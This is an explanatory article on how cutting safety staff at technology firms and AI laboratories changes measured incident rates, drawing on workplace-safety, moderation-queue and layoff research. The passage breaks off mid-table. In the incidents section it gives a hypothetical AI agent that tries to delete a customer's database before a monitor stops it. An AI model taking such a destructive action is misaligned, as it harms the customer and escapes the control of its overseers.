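# How cutting safety staff changes incident rates at technology firms

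## Safety staff, incidents and how incident rates are measured

Safety staff are the people at a firm whose main job is to prevent, find or limit harm from its operations or products. Factories have employed them for generations, and social media platforms and AI laboratories employ them too. In the 2020s several technology firms laid off safety staff, broke up their teams or gave part of their work to software. Twitter, now X, is the best-known case. Critics expect the cuts to lead to more accidents and abuse. Firms have replied that other people still do the work, or that software does it better.

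The disagreement is about how often things go wrong before and after a firm cuts safety staff. These rates are hard to compare because the people who leave are often the ones who counted the incidents, so recorded incidents can fall even as the firm becomes more dangerous. No one has yet isolated the effect of cutting a safety team at an AI laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, where "safety staff", "cut" and "incident" mean somewhat different things.

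### Who does safety work

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Occupational Health and Safety Specialists and Technicians*, specialists inspect and test workplaces and equipment, write up their findings, train workers, and investigate the causes of accidents. In a factory, a specialist might check the lighting or ventilation while a technician checks that people are wearing their masks and hard hats. The same few people therefore work to prevent injuries and write part of the injury record.

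Platforms call their safety work "trust and safety". TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the field's professional association, describes a dozen or so kinds of team. Policy writers decide what users may post. Operations staff run the daily moderation, check its quality, supervise outside vendors and handle emergencies. Engineers build the software that catches violations and the tools users need to make complaints. Data scientists estimate how much rule-breaking material is on the platform, and threat researchers trace networks of abusers. At a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

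Moderators, the safety staff outsiders usually think of, have to work quickly. Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student who interviewed moderators in India, found that they typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* gives a similar range of 10 to 30 seconds per decision and notes that a moderator may make thousands of these decisions in a shift. Chatterjee watched moderators work over shared screens and saw them take the quick items first and leave the complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it.

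AI laboratories divide safety work differently. An alignment team tries to make models act as their developers and users intend. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes one such team, whose researchers review real failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), turn them into repeatable tests, and train new models to avoid those failures.

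Evaluators of dangerous capabilities assess whether a model could help someone do something catastrophic, or do it unprompted. At OpenAI, a team named Preparedness has done this work. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes one post on the team. The holder works out plausible routes to disaster in areas such as biology and cyberattack, checks with technical colleagues that the tests cover those routes, and estimates how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

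Product safety is more like trust and safety on a platform. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that writes the usage policy for the company's Claude models, tests each model before release, and runs classifiers, which are models that watch conversations for particular kinds of violation. People review some of what the classifiers flag, and others on the team investigate suspicious accounts and read hacker forums. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team concluded that it could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, the team built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Any spam these measures prevented won't appear in an incident log, and safety work in general is hard to measure because the incidents it prevents can't be counted.

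Job listings and company posts describe safety work as the employer would like it to go. They show fairly well what a firm could lose by cutting its safety team, but they are poor evidence of how well the team was doing.

### Four changes that go by the name of "cuts"

A layoff is the plainest case of cutting safety staff, and the firm loses most of what those people knew about its systems and past failures. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, laid off staff across the company in 2026, and employees told the *Guardian* that the content reviewers were badly hit. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). These figures are employees' estimates and do not come from payroll records.

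Safety staff can also shrink without layoffs, when people leave and are not replaced. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. A resignation becomes a cut if the post stays empty. Giving the work to someone who also has another job falls somewhere in between. When OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving in July 2026, the plan was for an executive in charge of both research and safety to take over, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

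A firm may instead dissolve a safety team but keep its members, in which case a headcount would show no change. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had done this with its Preparedness team. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that responsibility went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that apparently nobody lost a job. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says that its research leaders in these areas all report to the head of safety. The two accounts mostly agree on who now does what but differ on whether a team still exists.

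Google took the milder step of moving a team intact. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google moved roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to the part of the company closer to lobbying and public policy. Some people inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. If that happens, staff numbers will not reflect it.

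Finally, a firm can replace people with software. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of Meta's content review by June 2026, and that the company expected the share to grow by the end of the year. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees complained the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. The article also includes Meta's response that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. Both could be right, because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while results in the smaller languages get worse.

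Real cases mix these changes, as Meta's did, and some personnel news fits none of them. For example, OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 over what it called a breach of trust. The dispute is about conduct and may not change the team's size, but it could affect what the remaining staff are willing to report.

### Incidents and incident rates

An incident is an event in which a product or operation caused harm or came close to it. Some definitions exclude near misses. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". Its wording, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. If an AI agent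 tries to delete a customer's database and a monitor stops it in time, that is an incident under the broader definition but not under the OECD's. Near misses are worth including because they are usually more common than disasters, so a change in their frequency is easier to see.

An incident rate divides the number of incidents by some measure of exposure, that is, of how much opportunity there was for things to go wrong. For injuries at work the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this formula:

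incidence rate = (injuries and illnesses × 200,000) / hours worked

The 200,000 in the incident rate formula is the number of hours that 100 employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is cases per 100 full-time workers per year. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics example, a company with 11 cases in 130,000 hours worked has a rate of 16.9 (11 × 200,000 ÷ 130,000).

In an invented extension of this example, ABC makes 65,000 machines that year and then lays off 30 percent of its workforce. The remaining workers work faster and make 65,000 machines again, in 91,000 hours and with 9 injuries. The injury rate based on hours worked rises 17 percent, from 16.9 to 19.8, while the rate based on machines built falls 18 percent, from 11 injuries per 65,000 machines to 9. The rate ratio, which is the rate after a change divided by the rate before it, is 1.17 by hours worked and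 0.82 by machines built.

Both figures are correct. Somebody deciding whether to take a job on ABC's production line needs the first, and somebody asking how many injuries occur per machine built needs the second. But after layoffs, a firm and its critics can each pick the figure that suits them.

Hours worked are mostly irrelevant on a platform or at an AI laboratory because the people at risk are users and bystanders. Posts viewed or model runs are better measures of exposure. Platforms often report prevalence, which is the share of content that breaks the rules or the share of views that go to such content. If an AI laboratory's agents carry out three times as many tasks as a year ago and have twice as many incidents, the system is safer per task. An outsider who sees only the incident count would conclude that it has become less safe.

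Incident rates are also unreliable when there are few incidents. A workshop with ten full-time employees logs about 20,000 hours a year, so its rate is 10 in a year with one injury and zero in a year with none. OSHA (2016), the US regulator of workplace safety, suggests that small firms combine several years of cases and hours to get a more stable rate, and advises against judging a safety programme by this measure alone. The same caution applies to AI laboratories, because each has few serious incidents. If a laboratory had one serious incident in the year before a staff cut and two in the year after, the increase could easily be chance.

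### Why reports can fall while harm rises

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows how many incidents there were. Usually people know only how many reached a record, and the two numbers are connected like this:

reported incidents = true incidents × detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of true incidents that someone at the firm notices. The reporting rate is the share of those noticed incidents that somebody then records or discloses. A cut in safety staff can change all three terms on the right-hand side at once. Here is an invented case, with exposure the same in both years:

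| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 130 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| Incidents someone notices | 80 | 65 |
| Reporting rate | 90% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 72 | 52 |

Actual incidents have risen by 30 percent, but reports of them have fallen by 28 percent. A manager who looked only at the reports would conclude that the firm had become safer after cutting safety staff, and might reasonably cut more of them.

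Multiplying the two rates gives the share of true incidents that were recorded, which fell from 72 percent before the cut to 40 percent afterwards. True incidents would therefore have had to rise by 80 percent, from 100 to 180, for the number of reports to stay at 72. With any smaller increase, reports would fall and safety would appear to have improved.

The percentages are made up, but there are good reasons to expect detection to suffer when a firm cuts safety staff, because much of their work is noticing problems. OpenAI has advertised for a data scientist on Preparedness to help build monitoring systems that detect issues early. Anthropic's team summarizes individual interactions and looks across the summaries for patterns that seem harmless one at a time, such as an automated influence campaign. If nobody did that work, the campaign would continue without the firm knowing.

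Studies of layoffs have found that workers who fear for their jobs report fewer of their accidents. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 similarly predicted that other safety workers would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI defended the dismissals. The prediction comes from one side of a dispute, and outsiders would find it hard to check because there is no record of concerns that nobody raises.

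Conversely, a firm that hires investigators or installs better monitoring will probably report more incidents for a while, even if it is getting safer, because it detects more of them. It would be unfair to penalize it for the increase.

The identity also assumes that every report is of a real incident, which is plainly false on platforms. Chatterjee found that hurried moderators remove innocent posts as well as leaving bad ones up, so a count of removals includes mistakes. The best measures don't use the safety staff's own records. Deaths at work, for example, are hard to hide whatever the state of the safety department. On a platform, outside researchers can apply the same test to random samples of posts from before and after a cut.

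### Telling the effect of a cut from everything else

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show why the rate changed, because a confounder, meaning another change at the same time, could explain the result. Meta introduced new AI moderation systems in the same year that it laid off reviewers, so if wrongful removals rise, the software, the layoffs or both may be responsible. Financial trouble is a confounder in nearly every study of layoffs, since a firm that is short of cash may put off maintenance as well as lay people off.

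Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some groups but not for similar ones. An example would be a law that requires some towns, but not their neighbours, to cut the number of inspectors. Because the towns did not choose the cut in response to their own accident record, a later difference in accident rates between the two groups is more likely to come from the cut.

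Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate the effect of a staff cut. Suppose one platform cuts its moderators and prevalence rises from 10 to 16 rule-breaking views per 10,000, while prevalence on a similar platform that keeps its moderators rises from 10 to 13 over the same months. The method subtracts the second rise from the first and attributes the remaining 3 views per 10,000 to the cut, assuming that prevalence would otherwise have changed by the same amount on both platforms.

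That subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both platforms equally, such as a bitter election, but not the effect of a fall in detection at only one of them. If the figures had counted violations found by each platform's own staff, the platform with fewer moderators might well have looked safer.

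## How losing staff could raise or lower the number of incidents

Cutting safety staff could make incidents more common in at least five ways and rarer in at least three. These ways differ in how soon the effect should appear and which figures should change first, so researchers with good records can sometimes tell which of them is responsible.

### Longer queues

Safety staff often work through a queue, such as posts that users have reported or alerts from a monitoring system. In the simplest model, one reviewer handles reports one at a time, in the order they come in. Reports arrive at random and some take longer than others. The average time from a report's arrival to a decision is then:

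mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity here is the number of reports the reviewer could get through in an hour with no breaks between them. Suppose that 90 reports arrive every hour:

| Capacity per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6 minutes |
| 95 | 12 minutes |
| 91 | 1 hour |
| 90 or less | grows without limit |

Losing the first 5 percent of capacity adds 6 minutes to the wait, and losing the next 4 percentage points adds another 48. The second loss adds more because reports arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with almost no spare capacity can't clear one bunch before the next arrives.

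According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024), platforms typically assign jobs to reviewers at random to keep workloads fair, so each reviewer in effect has a separate queue. Treating thousands of moderators as one reviewer is therefore a less crude simplification than it looks.

Facebook's simulator of its own review queues behaves in much the same way. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a group of reviewers in Texas, with 1,660 hours available, takes on an extra queue that raises its work from 1,601 hours to 1,653. The average time to a decision rises sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343, with 3 percent more work. The simple formula would have predicted a little over eightfold. Facebook obscured some of the paper's figures to protect company information, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

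Makhijani and colleagues also say they needed a simulator because arrivals and staffing change through the day and the system often has more work than it can handle. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, treat this overload as permanent. In their simulations, reviewers can get to only 1 to 20 percent of the posts in the queue. Software ranks the posts, and most drop out unreviewed once users stop viewing them. If such a platform cuts a tenth of its reviewers, it reviews about a tenth fewer posts, dropping the lowest-ranked of those it would have reviewed. Harm should then rise gradually. The simple formula probably fits urgent queues better, where the platform aims to answer every report.

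In either case the effect should show up within days. The backlog and the time to a decision change first, followed by the number of views harmful posts get before someone removes them. The number of removals may well fall in the meantime. Because the effect depends so much on spare capacity, a cut that makes no noticeable difference at one firm could overwhelm another that loses the same share of its staff.

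### Lost knowledge

People who leave also take knowledge with them. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who study how organisations learn, published a model of organisational forgetting in 1990, based on wartime shipyards. It treats what an organisation knows as a stock that leaks and that experience refills:

knowledge this month = (share retained × knowledge last month) + experience gained this month

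Experience in a shipyard means ships built, and for a safety team it would mean incidents investigated and tests run. In an invented example, a team retains 90 percent of its knowledge each month and gains 10 units. Its knowledge levels off at 100 units, because at that point it loses as much each month as it gains.

A layoff then removes people who held 30 of those units. If the remaining staff keep learning at the old pace, the stock climbs from 70 to 84 in six months and to about 92 in a year. But a smaller team will probably investigate fewer incidents. If it gains only 7 units a month, the stock stays at 70. The layoff may also prompt other people to quit. If those departures also lower the share retained each month to 85 percent, the stock eventually falls to 47.

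The argument is weakest in linking the loss of knowledge to departures. Argote and colleagues found that knowledge decays, but they could not show that staff turnover was the cause. Much of a shipyard's knowledge is in its equipment and written procedures, which remain when people leave. A young safety team at an AI laboratory may have less written down and so lose more knowledge when people leave, though this is a guess.

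Lost knowledge does no harm until somebody needs it, so this effect should appear slowly and unevenly. Incidents should take longer to diagnose before they become more frequent. Problems the firm had already solved should come back, especially in older systems that few remaining staff helped to build. Records of software defects after engineers leave are the closest thing to a direct test.

### Lost authority

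A firm can weaken its safety work without losing anyone, for example by moving launch decisions from an independent safety team to a product manager. Suppose that delaying a product by a month would cost the firm $1 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm. The firm would bear only $500,000 of that harm, through refunds and lawsuits, and the rest would fall on other people. A product manager whose job is to make money will launch, while an independent safety team with the power to delay the launch will probably delay it.

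If the firm then spreads the safety team among its product groups, the same people may find the same problem, but they now report it to a product manager who wants to launch and who also decides their promotions. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that when a firm merges its safety organisation into ordinary management, safety becomes "just another criterion" in its decisions.

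The time it takes to handle reports would not change. The number of launches that the firm delays or changes on safety grounds should shift first, perhaps within one or two releases. Extra incidents would come later and mostly in new products. If the team had never used its authority to delay a launch, and nobody had changed a plan because it might, losing that authority should make little difference.

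### Fear among survivors

Workers who survive a layoff have reason to worry about the next one. They may skip slow checks to look productive, and may not report near misses to avoid admitting mistakes.

Near misses reveal faults before they cause harm, so a firm whose frightened staff stop reporting them will leave faults in place that it would otherwise have fixed. Fear could also lower the number of incidents, because someone who expects to be blamed for an accident may check everything twice. Theory alone doesn't show which reaction is stronger, but there are experiments and surveys on it.

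Fear should take effect sooner than anything else on this list, because it can start with a rumour, before anyone has left. It should fade if no further layoffs follow. Reports of near misses and minor incidents should fall first, while serious incidents stay level or rise. If a firm recorded 50 near misses for every serious incident before a layoff and 20 afterwards, either people are reporting fewer near misses or a larger share of mishaps is ending badly.

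### Gradual loss of margin

The slowest mechanism comes from Rasmussen, who pictured work as going on inside three limits: bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push to cut costs, which moves work away from bankruptcy. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from an unmanageable workload. Both pushes tend to move it towards accidents.

A firm can become less safe without anyone deciding that it should. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Variations that save time and cause no accident tend to stick, and after enough of them the firm is working much closer to the limit of safe operation.

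Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, which makes the drift hard to see. If somebody skips one check, the others still prevent an accident. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the business had separately economised in how they handled cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each decision looked reasonable to the people who made it, but no one could see the combined effect. Rasmussen argued that without the final mistake, some other ordinary slip would very likely have triggered the accident later.

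Safety staff push in the opposite direction. Rasmussen thought that efforts to build a good safety culture work only as long as somebody keeps up the pressure. If that is right, the safety margin starts to shrink when a firm cuts safety staff, but the accident may come years later. In the meantime, costs fall and the incident rate looks fine. The early signs would be in routine records, such as overdue inspections, waived tests and exceptions to the rules. A study that counted the firm's accidents for a year would probably find no effect.

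This makes the theory hard to test. A firm could also have a quiet period followed by a disaster if the cut had no effect and the firm was unlucky. Rasmussen relied on court reports from accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which leave out firms that drifted without an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This is evidence that the theory is internally consistent, but it can't establish that real firms behave this way. To show that, researchers would have to measure the margin before and after a cut.

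### Software that does the work better

By the same queue formula, a firm can cut review capacity without adding delay if software handles some of the reports. Suppose that software settles 20 of the 90 reports that arrive each hour. Reviewers now receive 70, so the firm can cut its capacity by a fifth, from 100 reports an hour to 80, and still decide each one in 6 minutes. Users get an instant answer on the other 20.

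Software tends to handle the easy cases. If the remaining reports are harder and slow the reviewers to 72 an hour, the average time rises to 30 minutes. If they slow to 70 an hour, the backlog again grows without limit. A firm that plans its cut using the old average handling time would underestimate these delays.

Software can also make better use of the reviewers who stay. Platforms commonly rank posts for review by how many views they are getting or will probably get. Gocmen and colleagues found that it is sometimes better to delay reviewing a new video, because a short wait helps to show whether it will be forgotten or go viral. Meanwhile the reviewer can deal with a post that is attracting a steady audience. The researchers simulated this with the real viewing histories of about 14,000 YouTube videos and made-up probabilities that each one broke the rules. Their method prevented as many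 views of rule-breaking videos as the better existing methods, with 11 to 20 percent fewer reviewer hours. A platform that kept all its reviewers could instead reduce those views by at least 3.6 percent. Although this was a simulation, and Meta supported the research and employs two of the four authors, the result shows how a firm could cut reviewers without any loss of safety.

Cutting too many human reviewers could make moderation software less accurate. These systems learn from reviewers' decisions, and *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) points out that congestion in human review delays those decisions. A system with too few recent examples would presumably do worst on new kinds of abuse.

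If software causes an improvement, the improvement should begin when the software goes live, whatever the date of the layoffs. Decision times and prevalence should both fall quickly. Errors on unfamiliar material may rise gradually some months later.

### Safety work inside product teams

Safety staff who are spread among product teams lose independence, but they may be closer to important decisions. An outside reviewer often sees a product when it is nearly finished and expensive to change, while a colleague on the team can object to a design on the day someone proposes it. Engineers may also take more responsibility for safety when they can't leave it to a separate department.

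Rasmussen saw much merit in this. He observed that US regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to write detailed safety rules, by which time the technology had changed. They had begun to rely more on general duties, such as an employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards, and leave the details to people who knew the work. He thought this shift made the traditional separate safety organisation obsolete. He also thought that people work more safely when they can see the limits and practise near them, and that wide margins imposed from outside tend to wear away under pressure.

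But Rasmussen's conditions were that the people making the decisions understand the hazards, know the current state of the system, and have managers who will pay to maintain the defences. He noted that the public was concerned that general duties left too much to companies, and that governments had responded by requiring firms to document what they were doing. A firm would fail Rasmussen's conditions if it scattered its safety researchers without giving them the test results or time to study them, even if the researchers worked close to the product.

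If embedding works, teams should find more problems at the design stage and fewer just before release, so last-minute delays would become rarer. Delays would also become rarer if safety staff lost authority. A fall in blocked launches could therefore mean either that a firm has become better at design or that it has stopped listening to safety staff. Incidents after launch can show which, as can a record of how often safety concerns changed a design.

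### When extra protection makes people less careful

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States faced strong pressure to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of his argument, in which he identifies three dangers.

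An extra component can make all the others fail, as when an additional aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the plane. Similarly, an extra guard may secretly be working for the attackers. People may also slack off when they believe somebody else will catch the problem, which Sagan called social shirking. Finally, an organisation that feels well protected may take bigger risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 when cold weather caused two rubber seals to fail. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds after an official reminded them that there was a second seal. Other accounts attribute the disaster more to schedule pressure or to NASA's procedures for accepting risk.

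How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to one another. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, took the numbers from Sagan's model of shirking and varied them. A single guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack. In Sagan's version, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of everyone. In Bunn's alternatives, each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent or 5 percent of its current value. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, the chance of stopping it works out as follows:

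| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15 percent each | Minus 5 percent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Reading the table upwards shows the effect of a staff cut. On Sagan's assumption, going from five guards to two raises security from 56 to 84 percent. On the mildest assumption, the same cut lowers security from 99 to 92 percent, which makes an attack about nine times as likely to succeed.

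Bunn considered Sagan's version the least plausible, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think that six guards are worthless. He also gave reasons why guards might be more effective in larger groups. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and with more colleagues they might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task. But there was no public data on how strong any of these effects were. Bunn suggested collecting some through mock attacks designed by outsiders, since guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they were shirking.

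A later simulation partly supported Sagan. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan found that infiltrators could make security worse as a site hired more guards, while shirking alone only made protection more expensive. The shirking result depends partly on the assumption that managers keep hiring until they have made up for any lost protection. In the model, a site with 20 percent more guards than normal gets 16 percent less protection, because each guard is 30 percent less effective. Real managers might run out of money or patience before they made up that loss.

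Even if Sagan is right about adding people, removing them won't necessarily reverse the effect. Shirking depends on what people believe about the backup. Engineers who hear that the safety team has gone may check their own work more carefully. If the firm tells them that software now does the checking, or tells them nothing, they may keep relying on a weakened backup. Where a cut does make people more careful, product engineers should be running more of their own tests within weeks of the announcement, and the benefit should be largest at firms where several teams had been checking the same thing.

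## Experiments, surveys and cohort studies of workers who remain after layoffs

Fear of another layoff could make the remaining workers more careless or more careful. To find out, psychologists have staged layoffs in laboratories and surveyed workers at plants that were cutting jobs. Epidemiologists and economists have used payroll and medical records to track workers who kept their jobs. Most of this research finds that these workers' health gets worse. It is much less clear whether they have more accidents, partly because frightened workers report fewer of the accidents they have.

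### Staged layoffs

In 1999 the psychologist Tahira Probst and her colleagues surveyed 237 workers at two poultry-processing plants, one of which laid off an entire shift. Workers who feared a layoff paid less attention to safety and had more accidents and injuries, according to ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001). But a worker with a bad safety record has good reason to fear a layoff, so the survey left some doubt about whether the fear caused the accidents.

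Probst ran a laboratory experiment, published in 2002, in which she threatened some participants with layoffs and left others secure. *Safety and Insecurity* (Probst, 2004) reports that the threatened participants broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work. Probst thinks they concentrated on production instead, presumably hoping to keep their jobs. She created the threat herself, so a poor safety record could not have caused it. However, breaking a rule in a laboratory is very different from an injury, and participants could not lose a real job.

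The threat of losing a job may also affect how people think. In *Productivity, counterproductive and creativity*, Probst, Stewart and colleagues (2007) tested its effect on 104 students with an average age of 30. Those who believed their jobs were in danger thought less flexibly, according to Washington State Magazine's *Closing minds* (2009). If safety staff react the same way, the loss would be worst in jobs such as testing a new AI model, which require imagining failures that have not happened yet.

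Fear is only one possible reaction to a layoff. In van Dick, Drzensky and Heinz's *Goodbye or Identify* (2016), the survivors had no further layoffs to fear. The researchers divided 80 students in Frankfurt into 20 groups of one employer and three employees. The employees had ten minutes to drag sliders on a screen to the exact middle of a bar, but could surf the internet instead. They earned a fixed €8 however many sliders they completed, while their employer earned €0.03 for each correct one.

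Each employer then decided whether to lay off one employee. Doing so brought in €5 but lost that person's output, and a throw of the dice picked the victim. The remaining employees worked for another ten minutes and earned another €8. The average number of correct sliders per employee was:

| | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors of a layoff | 71 | 45 |
| Employees whose employer laid nobody off | 65 | 78 |

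After adjusting for first-round differences, survivors completed about 37 fewer sliders. They also felt less attached to their employer, which statistically accounts for about half of the gap, though that estimate is imprecise. Employers made the layoff decisions freely, but they didn't know how well their own employees had worked, and the two groups had started out much alike, so the decisions were close to random. The main weakness is the small sample of 24 survivors from 12 layoffs.

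These survivors had a guaranteed wage and no third round, so they can't have been working to save their jobs. They seem to have reduced their effort because they resented what the employer had done. Survivors' response therefore depends on the reason for the layoff. In most of the earlier experiments that van Dick and colleagues cite, the researcher blamed the layoff on a room-scheduling problem, and survivors worked harder afterwards. In a related experiment described in a London School of Economics blog post, survivors' performance fell most when they thought the employer was raising profits at the workers' expense, and did not fall when the rules forced the employer to lay someone off.

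Resentment also reduces output outside the laboratory. In a field experiment, the economist Matthias Sutter and his co-authors found that unfair treatment of some workers made unaffected colleagues less productive. The drop in productivity was close to the largest that researchers have found among workers whose own wages were cut. If the pattern holds for safety work, a profitable firm that cuts staff to save money should expect a worse reaction from those who remain than a firm visibly running out of cash.

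A firm's records would look different depending on whether its remaining workers were frightened or resentful. Frightened workers may produce more while skipping checks, so output rises as quality falls, whereas resentful workers do less of everything. Safety could suffer in both cases, because workers can easily skip careful checks and managers would have trouble noticing.

### What workers think the firm wants

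Sharon Parker and her colleagues surveyed 161 employees of a glass manufacturer over time and found, contrary to their prediction, that those with less secure jobs worked more safely. Probst noticed that the manufacturer was running safety campaigns and new safety training at the time. Workers there who wanted to keep their jobs therefore had a reason to be careful. The managers of the poultry plants, by contrast, expected the same output from fewer people.

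She tested this explanation on 136 production workers at a manufacturer in the Pacific Northwest. They answered questions about their job security, their safety record and how seriously the company took safety, which researchers call its safety climate. Among workers who thought the company took safety lightly, those with less secure jobs knew less about safety procedures, followed them less and had more near misses and injuries. All of these links were weaker among workers who thought the company took safety seriously.

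All the answers came from one questionnaire, given once, and a recent injury could easily produce some of the same pattern by worsening someone's view of both the company and their prospects there. Even so, the idea fits both the glass manufacturer and the poultry plants. It implies that engineers may conclude that careful work won't protect their jobs if their firm lays off its safety team, whereas they would learn little about how much it values safety from layoffs in marketing.

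Probst's data also weakly suggest under-reporting. Insecurity had a correlation of 0.32 with the number of near misses workers had been involved in, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with the number of accidents they had reported to a supervisor was only 0.15, which could be chance. Insecure workers may have had more mishaps and told their supervisors about a smaller share of them, but two questions answered by 136 people are limited evidence for this.

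### Eighty-six studies

Reviews of the wider literature appear much more conclusive. *Overstretched and unreciprocated commitment* (Quinlan and Bohle, 2009) reviewed twenty years of international research on downsizing and job insecurity. Of the 86 studies that met its quality standards, 73 (85 percent) found worse occupational health and safety. An earlier review, *The Health and Safety Effects of Job Insecurity* (Bohle, Quinlan and Mayhew, 2001), reported the same for 88 percent of 68 studies.

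The 85 percent figure counts every study equally, so it does not measure the size of the effect. A study in which injuries rose by 1 percent counts as much as one in which they doubled, and a survey of 100 people counts as much as a register of a million.

The count also depends on how many outcomes each study measured. Suppose that layoffs had no effect and that every study measured four unrelated outcomes, each as likely to improve as to worsen. If a reviewer counted a study as finding harm whenever at least one outcome worsened, 94 percent of the studies would qualify by chance. This example exaggerates how reviewers work, and 73 out of 86 is probably too high a share to be due to chance. But journals may also have been more willing to publish studies that found harm.

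The larger problem is that the studies measure many different outcomes, and some, such as high cholesterol, are not incidents. The 85 percent figure from Quinlan and Bohle's count combines injuries with illness and stress. The works that Bohle and colleagues cite include studies of cholesterol, sleep and sick leave, as well as studies of patients assaulting staff in hospitals that had cut jobs.

Newer studies make better comparisons but have much the same gap. Frone and Blais (2020), in *Organizational Downsizing, Work Conditions, and Employee Outcomes*, used a survey of 2,297 US workers from 2008 to 2011. They compared people whose employer had laid off staff in the past year with people whose employer had not. They point out that most prominent research had only compared survivors with one another. Survivors were worse off on 9 of 12 working conditions, including workload and conflicting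 demands, and on all 16 personal outcomes, which included fatigue, mood and health but not injuries.

In an article for VoxEU, the economists Ahammer, Grübl and Winter-Ebmer studied mass layoffs in Upper Austria between 1998 and 2014. They compared survivors with workers at other firms who would survive a mass layoff later, which should make the two groups similar even in ways a survey would miss. Survivors filled more prescriptions and had more hospital stays, and the effects grew over the following year and a half. The economists thought fear was a likelier cause than extra work. Smaller layoffs, which leave less work to redistribute, had somewhat stronger effects, and the effects appeared only in places with above-average unemployment.

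Bigger cuts don't reliably do more harm in Norway either. Claussen, Næss and colleagues (2013), in *Proof firm downsizing and diagnosis-specific disability pensioning in Norway*, found 25 percent more disability pensions over four years among people whose firms had shrunk by 30 to 59 percent, but no steady increase with the size of the cut. Their figures include people who had left the firm, but they are still a reason not to estimate the effect of a 50 percent cut by multiplying the effect of a 10 percent cut by five.

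### Injuries at 30 aluminium plants

The most direct evidence on injuries suggests the opposite of what the reviews found. In *Layoffs and the mental health and safety of remaining workers*, Elser, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2019) studied 15,502 hourly workers at 30 US plants of one aluminium manufacturer from 2003 to 2013. They counted a layoff whenever a plant's hourly workforce shrank by at least 20 percent in a quarter. They found seven layoffs at eight plants, most of them in 2009, during the Great Recession.

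For each layoff, the study compared the same workers in the quarter it happened and in the same quarter a year earlier. It then used difference-in-differences to compare that change with the change at plants that had no layoffs. The 95 percent interval in the table is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Per 1,000 workers in a quarter | Average | Change with layoffs | 95% interval |
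|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded injuries | 37.6 | −6 | −13 to +1 |
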